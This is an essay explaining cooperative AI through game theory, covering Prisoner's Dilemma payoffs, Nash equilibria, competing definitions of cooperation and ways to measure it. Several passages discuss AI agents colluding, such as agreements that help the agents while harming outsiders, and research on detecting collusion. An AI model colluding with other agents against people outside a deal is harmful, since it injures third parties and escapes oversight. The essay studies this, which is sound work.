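# Cooperative AI, collusion and payoff matrices: what counts as cooperation

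## Games, payoffs and the different meanings of "cooperation"

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, people and institutions can improve their joint welfare. Its researchers take much of their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on everyone's choices. "Cooperation" already had more than one technical meaning, besides its everyday one, before the field got its name. For example, two pricing programs that both keep their prices high may be cooperating in one sense but not in another, and many people would call their behaviour collusion.

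In game theory, a game consists of players, actions and payoffs. The *players* make the choices, and can be people, firms, states or computer programs. The *actions* are the options open to each player. A *payoff* is a number that represents how a player values an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. Payoffs need not represent money or selfish interests. If a player cares about a friend's comfort, the payoff already includes that concern, so adding it again would count it twice. A *payoff matrix* is a table that shows each player's payoff for every combination of the players' actions.

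### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known matrix in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, dates to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran an experiment with it. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story that gave it its name. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is labelled "cooperate", meaning with the accomplice and not the prosecutor, and confessing is labelled "defect".

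New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a common set of payoffs: a player gets 5 for defecting alone, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. One player picks the row and the other picks the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

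If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more in both cases, so it is a *dominant action*, meaning one that gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. Column faces the same payoffs, so defecting is dominant for Column too. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

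For this argument to work, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Row does not have to predict what Column will do, or distrust Column, since defecting gives Row a higher payoff even when Row is certain that Column will cooperate. Talking beforehand does not help by itself, because a promise to stay silent changes none of the eight payoffs in the table.

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its action while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only cell that qualifies, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. In each of the other three cells, a cooperating player can gain by defecting, going from 3 to 5 if the other player cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects.

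A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, since both players' payoffs rise from 1 to 3. Moving from the cell where only Row defects to mutual cooperation is not a Pareto improvement, since Row's payoff falls from 5 to 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium and also the only cell from which a Pareto improvement is possible.

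Any four payoffs in the same order (defecting alone best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone) produce the same dilemma, whatever the exact numbers, and nobody has to compare Row's payoffs with Column's. Adding the payoffs together makes sense only if a point for Row is worth as much as a point for Column. On that assumption, the totals in the table are 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. Some game theorists also require the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the best and the worst payoff. Here that average is 2.5, and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so two players who took turns defecting would do worse over time than two who always cooperated.

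Repeating the game changes the analysis. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it one hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on the study, pointed out that a game with no fixed end has equilibria other than constant defection. In one of them, each player follows a rule now called "grim": cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *p*. Two grim players expect 3/(1 − *p*) points each. A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later one, an expected 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation therefore earns at least as many expected points when *p* is one half or more. The players can sustain it without a contract and without ever having spoken to each other.

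### Common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict

Players' interests can agree much more or much less than they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that proposed the field, divides games into three classes. Whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others' in a game of *pure common interest*, and lowers the others' in a game of *pure conflict*. In *mixed-motive games*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

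The table below gives one small game for each class. The payoffs for the first two games follow matrices in *Review of Strategic Situations*, and the third game is matching pennies.

| Row's action, Column's action | Common interest: which side to drive on | Mixed motive: where to meet | Pure conflict: matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, first | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, −1 |
| first, second | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
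| second, first | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| second, second | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, −1 |

Two drivers who meet on a road do not care which side is the rule as long as both keep to it. They can still fail to coordinate, because the game has two equilibria with equal payoffs. In the middle game, two friends want to meet in town and each has a favourite place. Both would rather meet at the other's favourite than not meet at all, so they agree on meeting but disagree on where. In matching pennies, each player shows a coin. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ, so the players have no shared interest.

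The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a mixed-motive game, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would most like to be the only defector. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a curriculum on cooperative AI, classifies nearly all human interactions as mixed-motive, including those within a family, a sports team or a workplace.

Pure conflict is rare among possible games, as a taxonomy by Robinson and Goforth (2005) shows for the simplest case, with two players and two actions each. If each player ranks the four outcomes from worst to best, with no ties, there are 24 possible rankings per player and 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the rows or the columns doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times among these pairs. That leaves 144 distinct games, a count that *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) also calculates.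 Rapoport and Guyer (1966) had counted 78, because they also treated two games as the same if they differed only in which player was which. Robinson and Goforth kept those games separate and arranged all 144 in a twelve-by-twelve grid in which neighbouring games have similar properties, as *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) describes.

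A game is one of pure conflict when Column's ranking is the exact reverse of Row's. This is true of 24 of the 576 pairs, and dividing by four as before gives 6 of the 144 games, or about 4 per cent. Another 6 are games of pure common interest, in which the two rankings are identical. The other 132 mix conflict and common interest.

These figures count kinds of game, not how often people play each kind. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world as well, but they give two reasons for thinking that the simple case overstates it. First, rankings leave out the size of gains and losses. If one player stands to gain much and the other to lose little, a payment between them can leave both better off. Second, a third player will usually give some pair a reason to work together, "if only against the third player", who then loses from their cooperation.

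The Prisoner's Dilemma is also unusual among the 144 games. *TMGBench* (2024), which uses all of them to test the strategic reasoning of language models, reports that 108 have one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none, counting only equilibria in which neither player randomises. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) notes that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a category to itself among Rapoport and Guyer's 78 games. It is the only one in which both players have a dominant action and both would be better off if neither took it. Those two conditions fix the order of all four payoffs for each player, so no other game can satisfy them. Researchers who use the Prisoner's Dilemma as their standard test of cooperation are therefore using a rather special case.

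### Four uses of the word

In its narrowest sense, "cooperate" is a label on a row or column of a payoff matrix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it marks the action that gives both players more when both take it than when neither does. Renaming the two actions A and B would not change the dominant action or the equilibrium. Many games, such as two friends choosing where to meet, have no action that fits the label.

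A second use concerns agreements. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) described von Neumann and Morgenstern's earlier theory of coalitions as cooperative and contrasted it with his own, which assumes that each player acts independently. Today a game is called *cooperative* if the players can make binding agreements, which something outside the game will enforce, and *non-cooperative* if they cannot. The distinction does not depend on whether the players get along. *Some Fundamental Distinctions, Categories, and Terminology*, a list of basic terms, treats the degree of conflict and the enforceability of agreements as separate features of a game, and includes an intermediate case in which players can talk but cannot bind themselves.

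The Prisoner's Dilemma is normally a non-cooperative game in this sense, even though one of its actions is called "cooperate". If the players can sign a contract that fines a defector 3, defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector yields −2 instead of 1. Cooperating is then the dominant action, as it would be with any fine above 2. Cooperative game theorists usually leave out such details and ask what each group of players could secure by acting together. Without the fine, a player acting alone can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, and the pair can reach a total of 6. If they can transfer payoffs to each other, they only have to settle how to divide the 6.

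Computer scientists use "cooperative" in a third way. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls a setting cooperative when all the agents receive the same reward, competitive when their rewards sum to zero, and mixed-motive when each has its own reward and their interests partly agree and partly conflict. It also calls a setting cooperative when the agents have separate rewards but all aim to raise the average.

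That variant removes the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each program tries to maximize the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to both, a lone defection 2.5 and mutual defection 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other program does. Programs that learn from a single shared number face a different problem. As Du and colleagues explain, they cannot tell from that number whose action produced it, so a program that did nothing useful gets the same credit as its partner. The same review also covers mixed-motive games under the heading of cooperation, and there the word has to mean something closer to its everyday sense.

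In everyday speech, people cooperate when they work together towards a goal, usually knowing that they are doing so. This fourth use is the loosest, and it differs from each of the others. Suppose that Tanya and Cinque both stay silent because each has misunderstood the prosecutor's offer. Both have taken the action labelled "cooperate", but they had no binding agreement and no shared reward, and few people would say that they had worked together. Two warehouse robots that learn from one shared reward are in a cooperative setting in the computer scientists' sense even while they block each other in an aisle. Two companies that settle a bitter lawsuit by contract are playing a cooperative game because their agreement is binding, though every pound that one of them wins comes from the other. Two players who use the grim trigger strategy and cooperate round after round are working together in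 a non-cooperative game.

Dafoe and colleagues tie cooperation to gains in welfare, which can be joint or social, rather than to any of these features. *Joint welfare* is the combined well-being of the agents who are cooperating, while *social welfare* also includes the well-being of everyone else affected, even if their payoffs do not appear in the matrix.

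## How cooperative AI defines its subject

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as AI research that helps individuals, whether humans or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted a narrow definition because they feared that the name would otherwise absorb related ideas such as "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI". They call a situation a *problem of cooperation* when agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. For example, a self-driving car in heavy traffic may need to cross several lanes. A second car could make room, but this is acceptable to it only if the first car moves on and does not stay in front of it. If the first car cannot credibly promise that, the second keeps the gap closed.

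Such problems can arise even when the players agree on the best outcome. In one of the paper's small games, both players get 1, their highest payoff, if both take the first action. If only Row takes it, Row gets −0.1. Column does better with the first action whatever Row does, so a Row who knows Column's payoffs can safely take it too. A Row who does not know them may avoid the first action out of caution, and both players then miss the best outcome only because Row does not understand Column. Dafoe and colleagues group the abilities that cooperation requires under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They count anything from informal norms to courts and voting systems as institutions.

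### What the founding definition includes

The definition always refers to a particular set of agents. Dafoe and colleagues say that for any given situation and set of agents the problem is "relatively well defined and unambiguous". This description fits some games better than others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from one player defecting to both cooperating raises the pair's total payoff but lowers the defector's. The move is an improvement if joint welfare means the total, but not if every cooperating agent must gain.

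Counting only Pareto improvements avoids that difficulty but leaves another. The two friends each have a favourite place to meet, and neither place is a Pareto improvement on the other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have mostly studied mixed-motive games with a single cooperative outcome. When there are several such outcomes and the players rank them differently, the aim of improving joint welfare does not determine which to choose, so two agents who are both willing to cooperate can still fail because each holds out for a different outcome.

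Cooperative AI also takes agents' fundamental preferences as given. A researcher who keeps strictly to the definition asks how two agents can both get more of what they want, without asking whether they should want it. Under this definition, two fraudsters who do not trust each other have a cooperation problem, just as two charities in the same position do.

The definition excludes pure conflict, because one player can gain only if the other loses. That leaves out some of the best-known work in AI, including programs for chess, go and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort papers on multi-agent topics, then compared what different fields cited. Roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Sorting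 by keyword is imprecise, but the gap is large.

Researchers may have favoured two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, partly because they are easier to solve. When two players' payoffs always sum to zero, a computer can efficiently find a strategy that guarantees the best worst-case result. Mixed-motive games offer no such guarantee in general, and they raise problems of trust that chess does not.

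Even a contest can involve cooperation, depending on which agents a researcher studies. When two teams of programs play Capture the Flag, the teams are in pure conflict because each gains only at the other's expense, but the members of each team share a common interest. A researcher who studies only one team is therefore studying cooperation.

### Horizontal and vertical problems

Many AI agents act for a *principal*, the person or organisation whose interests they are supposed to serve. AI alignment is the problem of making an agent's preferences match what its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, because the principal's wishes have priority over the agent's. They contrast it with "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have preferences that all deserve consideration. Cooperative AI is mainly concerned with horizontal problems, and alignment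 is largely outside its scope.

Two companies might each send an AI agent to negotiate over a shared warehouse. Getting each agent to do what its own company wants is a vertical problem. The companies may still disagree about the hours and how to split the rent, which is a horizontal problem. Perfect alignment solves only the vertical problem. If the companies' payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, two perfectly aligned agents that cannot make binding agreements have the same reason to defect as their principals would. This is why *What is Cooperative AI?*, a course page by the Cooperative AI Foundation, includes among its learning aims explaining why alignment may not be enough when many AI systems interact.

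An aligned agent and its principal have a pure common interest, so game theorists can treat their relationship as a special case of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues accept this, but they think alignment and cooperative AI should concentrate on different problems. Alignment researchers try to shape or control an agent's preferences. Cooperative AI researchers work on horizontal problems and study bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment, which matter most when neither side has authority over the other.

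The distinction assumes that one can tell the agents apart. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) challenges that assumption, since developers can copy an AI agent, branch it into several versions or train one version further. Two copies of the same negotiator may work for rival companies and still resemble each other more than any two people do. If one copy helps the other, it is unclear whether it is cooperating with a second agent or treating both as itself, and the definition gives no rule for whether to count them as one agent or two.

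### The individual and the planner

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish two research perspectives. Researchers who take the *individual perspective* try to achieve one agent's goals in a setting where cooperation is possible, usually by improving that agent's skills, such as a self-driving car's ability to negotiate for space. Those who take the *planner perspective* try to promote some notion of social welfare for a whole population, usually through policies, institutions or rules, such as a charge for driving into a crowded city centre.

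The perspectives overlap, since a good planner has to understand what individuals want, and an individual sometimes does best by proposing a rule that helps everyone. But they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same act because they count different people's welfare. Two police officers may back each other up on dangerous calls and also keep quiet about each other's bribes. Both habits benefit the pair, so an assistant that advised one officer and cared only about that officer's goals could recommend both. A police chief responsible for the city would welcome the backup but want to stop the silence about bribes.

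*Interactions across multiple games* (2025) models this conflict simply. The same players sometimes meet in a "good" game, where cooperation has a social value *V*<sub>G</sub> above zero, and sometimes in a "bad" game, where it has a value *V*<sub>B</sub> below zero. If the games occur with probabilities *p*<sub>G</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, cooperation in both is worth *p*<sub>G</sub>*V*<sub>G</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*V*<sub>B</sub> to the planner, and cooperation in neither is worth 0. The planner most prefers cooperation only in the good game and least prefers cooperation only in the bad one.

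Suppose cooperation is worth 2 to the planner in the good game and −5 in the bad game. If the bad game comes up 20 per cent of the time, cooperation in both games is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 on average, so the planner would tolerate the bribery for the sake of the mutual support. At 30 per cent, the value is 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the planner would prefer officers who never cooperate, even if the officers' own payoffs are the same in both cases.

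A planner in this position may reshuffle teams. Players who follow the grim rule can sustain cooperation only while they are likely enough to meet again, and frequent reshuffling can make another meeting too unlikely. This would undermine the pact of silence about bribes, but it could also undermine the mutual support on dangerous calls.

The planner's verdict also depends on whose welfare the planner counts. Dafoe and colleagues refer to the welfare of "an interacting population", which could mean only the police force or everyone in the city. A planner who counted only the officers would have no reason to object to the bribes.

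### Cooperative intelligence

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the field differently, as an effort to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". That term has several definitions. A common one is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many settings and with many kinds of other agents. An employee of the foundation who had collected descriptions of cooperative AI concluded that people in the field had not agreed on a single definition and were still discussing the field's boundaries.

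This notion and the founding definition treat outsiders differently. Imagine two factories that each spend 8 a year on treating their waste. They could instead build a pipe to the river for 10 a year. Neither would pay for it alone, but by sharing the cost they spend 5 each and save 3 each. The pipe does 10 worth of damage to a town downstream. Joint welfare, counting only the factories, rises by 6. If a point of cost matters equally to everyone, social welfare falls by 4. An AI tool that helped the factories reach this agreement would solve a problem of cooperation under the founding definition, but an agent that arranged such deals would not show cooperative intelligence, because it would reach its goals at the expense of social welfare.

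Without the town, the two sums are the same and the disagreement disappears. An agreement that only moves money around is harder to classify. Suppose two bidders value a painting at 100 and 80. If they compete, the first wins at about 80. If the second agrees to stay away in return for a share of the savings, the first may pay only 10. The bidders gain 70 between them and the seller loses 70, so the simple sum of payoffs does not change. The deal does not promote social welfare, but it reduces it only if sellers respond by offering fewer paintings or if the losses matter more to them than the gains do to the bidders.

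The definitions also describe different kinds of thing. The founding definition describes a class of problems for researchers to work on. Cooperative intelligence is a property of an agent, so a single act can at most be evidence of it. The foundation's course also separates cooperative *capabilities*, which are what an agent is able to do, from cooperative *dispositions*, which are what it tends to do. For example, a program might be excellent at finding agreements but seldom look for one.

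A small tournament shows why the range of other agents matters. Three programs play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, so a game lasts five rounds on average. One program always cooperates, one always defects, and one follows the grim rule. Each plays the other two and a copy of itself.

| Program | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against grim | Average own payoff | Average total for the pair |
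|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 28.3 |
| Always defects | 25 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Grim | 15 | 4 | 15 | 11.3 | 24.3 |

The constant defector earns the highest payoff for itself, the constant cooperator produces the highest joint payoff, and grim comes second on both measures. A researcher who wanted to rank the three by cooperative intelligence would have to decide how much weight to give an agent's own goals relative to social welfare, which the definition does not specify. The ranking also depends on the opponents. The constant defector leads on its own payoff because it can exploit the constant cooperator. Without that opponent, the average own payoffs are 9.5 for grim, 7.5 for the constant cooperator and 7 for the constant defector.

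*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) deals with this difficulty by using only situations in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. A game with an easily exploited partner would not qualify, because an agent can do well there by defecting. The study starts from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and adds a wide range of co-players. Its tests run in Concordia, a software framework in which agents built on language models act out social situations in text.

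The restriction makes cooperative intelligence measurable, but it also changes what the researchers measure. "Mutual gains" are gains for the agents taking part, so if an agreement in one of the scenarios hurt someone outside it, this score alone would not show the harm. In practice, a test of cooperative intelligence can measure something closer to joint welfare than to social welfare.

### From too little cooperation to too much

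*Foundations of Cooperative AI*, by Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), proposes a research agenda for the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, with cooperation as the goal. According to *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld share a mainly "mechanism design" viewpoint with Dafoe and colleagues. In mechanism design, a designer decides what should happen and then looks for rules under which the players will choose it. A simple example is the contract that fines a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The approach assumes that someone has already decided which forms of cooperation are desirable, and the players' payoffs alone are not enough to decide this.

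Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give that judgement a larger place by treating collusion, which they define as unwanted cooperation, as one of three kinds of failure among AI agents. In the other two, miscoordination and conflict, the agents cooperate too little. Dafoe and colleagues had already warned that cooperating agents can harm the people they exclude, as criminals do when they use online reputation systems to find reliable partners. But they discussed this as a possible downside of progress in the field, whereas Hammond and colleagues made it one of the main problems to study.

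The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* follows the wider agenda and describes agents from different providers that buy services from one another, divide work and negotiate for different users. Citing Hammond and colleagues, it lists collusion, free-riding, exploitation, conflict and deceptive bargaining as possible results of individually rational behaviour. The foundation's grant priorities also include methods for detecting and preventing collusion between AI models.

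This work does not fit the founding definition well. A regulator who blocks the factories' pipe costs the factories 6 and saves the town 10. Research that helps the regulator makes the two factories worse off, so it does not improve their joint welfare. The research could fit the definition if the town were counted as a participant. If the town pays the factories 8 a year in total to keep treating their waste, they get 2 more than the pipe would have saved them, and the town loses 8 instead of 10. All the parties are then better off than with the pipe, although many people would object that the town should not have to pay. A definition that refers to social welfare covers the research without this change, because it already counts the town's losses.

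### Measuring cooperation against a selfish baseline

None of these definitions gives a researcher a number for how cooperative a particular behaviour was. Assigning one is harder than 2×2 games suggest, because richer environments usually lack the "cooperate" label that one action already has in those games. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes experiments on "sequential social dilemmas", in which learning agents act over many steps and become more or less cooperative depending on the environment and their cognitive capacity. To say how cooperative such an agent was, a researcher has to judge a whole course of action.

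Existing measures of cooperation examine different things. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) finds that earlier researchers looked for cooperation in how an environment links the agents, in what a task requires, in the team's objective, or in what the agents actually did. One test classifies a solvable task as requiring cooperation if no single agent could complete it. This describes only the task, and a team may still fail at it. Another method changes one agent's action and calculates how much a teammate's behaviour would change. It measures influence whether or not the influence helps, so a robot that blocks its teammates' way through a doorway may score highly.

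In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) complain that researchers often judge cooperativeness by an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach, and that existing formal definitions produce category errors, conceptual confusions and false conclusions. They propose measuring cooperation by comparing what happened, within a chosen horizon of time and space, with what a self-interested agent would have brought about in similar circumstances, given how the other agents behave.

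To find the selfish baseline, the researcher turns the game into a problem with a single decision-maker by treating the other agents' behaviour as part of the environment. The resulting model, a *Markov decision process*, specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the rewards. The researcher can then calculate the plan that would earn the remaining agent the most reward, and compare its results with those of the agent's actual behaviour. This is simpler than solving the full game, which requires working out how all the agents would respond to one another.

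In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple version of the comparison is the pair's total payoff under Row's actual behaviour minus the total that a selfish Row would have produced against the same Column. In the repeated game, the chance of another round is again 80 per cent.

| Column's behaviour | A selfish Row would | Row actually | Total with selfish Row | Actual total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
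| Cooperates, one round | defect | cooperates | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Defects, one round | defect | cooperates | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Grim, repeated game | cooperate throughout | cooperates throughout | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Grim, repeated game | cooperate throughout | defects throughout | 30 | 13 | −17 |

Row takes the action labelled "cooperate" in the first three cases and gets three different scores. Cooperating with a defector scores highest because it adds the most to the pair's total, even though Row ends up with nothing. Cooperating with a grim player scores zero because a selfish Row would do the same, since constant cooperation earns it 15 and constant defection only 9. If Row defects against the grim player, both its own payoff and the pair's total are lower than if it had played selfishly.

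The horizon can change whether a move counts as cooperative. If the researcher looks only at the first round against a grim player, a selfish Row would defect, so cooperating scores +1. Over the whole game, the same move scores zero. Barnett and colleagues let the user choose the horizon, so a score means little unless the horizon is reported with it. A spatial horizon should matter in the same way, since it would determine whether the total includes the town downstream.

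Scoring cooperation with a grim player as zero is open to dispute. Row arguably deserves no special credit for acting in its own interest, but much of game theory studies how selfish players manage to cooperate, and this score would not count their success. *Fig* (2026), an evaluation tool for AI agents, defines cooperation as coordinating actions with another agent for a mutually beneficial outcome, and similarly does not count "ordinary competent play" by itself. Unlike the score above, that definition could count two grim players as cooperating if they had coordinated.

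### How the definitions classify the same cases

The next table applies the founding definition, the notion of cooperative intelligence and the simple selfish-baseline score to four cases. The results for the founding definition depend on the assumption that every cooperating agent has to gain.

| Case | Improves joint welfare? | Shows cooperative intelligence? | Score against a selfish baseline |
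|---|---|---|---|
| A driver keeps to the side that the oncoming driver uses | Yes, both avoid a crash | Weak evidence, from one easy setting | 0, a selfish driver would do the same |
| A factory pays half the cost of the waste pipe | Yes, for both factories | No, the town loses more than they gain | 0, paying half saves it money |
| Row cooperates once with a defector | No, only Column gains | Doubtful, Row gives up its own payoff | +3 |
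| A chess player loses on purpose | No, pure conflict | No, it abandons its goal and creates no overall gain | 0, the total cannot change |

The driver and the factory both score zero because the selfish-baseline score measures departure from self-interest, although one act prevents a crash and the other pollutes a river. The score therefore cannot by itself distinguish a harmless convention from a harmful deal when both benefit everyone taking part. The founding definition also groups the two cases together, as successes. Only cooperative intelligence distinguishes them, and using it requires knowing who lives downstream and how much they lose.

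The classifications also leave out intention. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, argue that whether one person helped another depends on both what the person intended and what difference the action made, so their psychological model of how people assign responsibility combines the two. If Row had cooperated with the defector only because it misread the rules, its score would still be +3. That score may be right for measuring how an agent's behaviour affects others, but the misreading also matters to someone deciding how far to trust the agent next time.

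## What a payoff matrix says and what the story adds

The payoff matrix of the Prisoner's Dilemma came before the story about prisoners. In 1950, Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people who cannot make binding agreements would learn to play a game's Nash equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they saw their game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. That argument depends only on the payoffs. Nash's doctoral dissertation, from the same year, includes a game with the same structure as the second of its six examples, but gives it no special emphasis.

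Tucker added the prisoners to explain the game in a talk to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005), who republished the handout from that talk, dates it to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". Historians often credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma" as well, but its earliest known appearance in print is in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. The mistake may come from a version of the handout published in 1983, which added the phrase as a subtitle.

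The story did much more than the numbers to make the game famous. Guerra-Pujol (2013), in *The Parable of the Prisoners*, notes that the game has attracted more attention than any of the other 77 two-player games in the older count. Johnson and Salahshour (2026), in *Seventy-five years later, the prisoner's dilemma narrative continues to impart new wisdom*, argue that the original story hinted at a solution to the problem it described. If they are right, the story contained information that the eight payoffs do not.

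### What a payoff represents

A payoff combines everything a player cares about in an outcome into one number, so prison sentences are not yet payoffs. In Conversable Economist's *The prisoners dilemma celebrating its 70th anniversary* (2020), each prisoner serves two years if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves eight. These sentences produce a Prisoner's Dilemma if each prisoner cares only about spending less time in prison.

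Suppose instead that the prison sentences stay the same, but informers can expect a beating that each prisoner dreads as much as two extra years in prison. The beating changes the payoffs. If the other prisoner stays silent, confessing is now as bad as three years in prison, compared with two for silence. If the other confesses, confessing is as bad as seven years, compared with eight for silence. Each prisoner now wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual silence has become an equilibrium. If the beating were as bad as four extra years, silence would be better in both cases.

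Affection changes a game in the same way. Suppose the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 are sums of money, and Row values each pound that Column gets at a fraction *w* of a pound of its own. Against a cooperator, Row's payoff is 3 + 3*w* for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so cooperating is better when *w* is above two thirds. Against a defector, Row's payoff is 5*w* for cooperating and 1 + *w* for defecting, so cooperating is better when *w* is above a quarter. If *w* is above two thirds for both players, they will cooperate, but they have not solved a Prisoner's Dilemma, because their game isn't one once the payoffs include their concern for each other.

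So the fact that decent people would not betray each other does not resolve the dilemma, and shows only that some situations that look like a Prisoner's Dilemma have different payoffs. The players also need not be selfish. Two medical charities that each care only about their own patients might compete for the same donors with expensive advertising. If each treats more patients by advertising, whatever the other does, both can still end up treating fewer than if neither had advertised.

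A player's payoff reflects its preferences, which can differ from what is good for the player or the people it represents. For example, a government may prefer an arms race that leaves its own citizens worse off.

### What the matrix leaves out

A reader cannot tell from the label "cooperate" in a payoff matrix what a player who cooperates is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that involves no crime. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, each would prefer the other's colour, and each must decide whether to hand over a cap or keep it. If a player's own cap is worth 1 to that player, the other cap 3, and both together 4, then keeping one's cap while receiving the other yields 4, a swap yields 3, no exchange yields 1, and giving a cap away for nothing yields 0. These payoffs have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating here means ordinary trade.

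The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised a more theatrical exchange, which Conversable Economist retells. A thief has stolen the Hope Diamond and agrees to sell it to a Mr. Big for a suitcase of cash. They plan for the thief to leave the diamond in a wheat field in one state while Mr. Big leaves the money in a wheat field in another. Each would do better by keeping what he has, whatever the other does. Their incentives are the same as Bill and Rose's, but the diamond belongs to somebody else, and a matrix for the thief and Mr. Big doesn't include the owner's payoff.

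A matrix also leaves out how the players reached an outcome. Two firms that both charge high prices may have agreed to do so, or each may have set its own price after reading the other's price list. Either way, each firm gets 3. If a manager feels bad about breaking a promise, that feeling lowers the payoff for defecting, but the matrix doesn't show the promise itself. Whether there was a promise often matters a great deal to people judging the firms' conduct, and it matters under most laws against price-fixing.

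### Two stories for one matrix

Conversable Economist uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to describe both a nuclear arms race between two states and price-setting by two firms. Each state reasons that it should build more weapons, either to keep up if the other state builds or to gain an advantage if it doesn't. Each firm reasons that it should cut its price, either to keep its customers if the other firm cuts or to win new ones if it doesn't. "Cooperate" means limiting arms in the first story and keeping prices high in the second.

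Both stories can therefore use the matrix with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table below adds an invented payoff for outsiders, who are people in other countries in the arms story and customers in the price story. To keep the sums simple, we assume that the players do not care about the outsiders, that all payoffs measure well-being, and that a point is worth the same to everyone.

| Outcome | Players' payoffs | Players' total | Other countries | Social total, arms | Customers | Social total, prices |
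|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 | −6 | 0 |
| One defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

People in other countries gain when the two states limit their arms, because a war between them becomes less likely or less destructive. When both firms keep prices high, the firms gain 4 between them and the customers lose 6 compared with what they would get if the firms competed. The customers pay 4 of that to the firms in higher prices. Nobody receives the other 2, which is the loss to people who would have bought at the lower price and now go without.

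The players have the same incentives in both stories. Defecting is dominant, and the grim rule or a large enough fine can sustain cooperation between the firms or between the states. A game theorist who knew only the players' payoffs could not tell which story the game came from.

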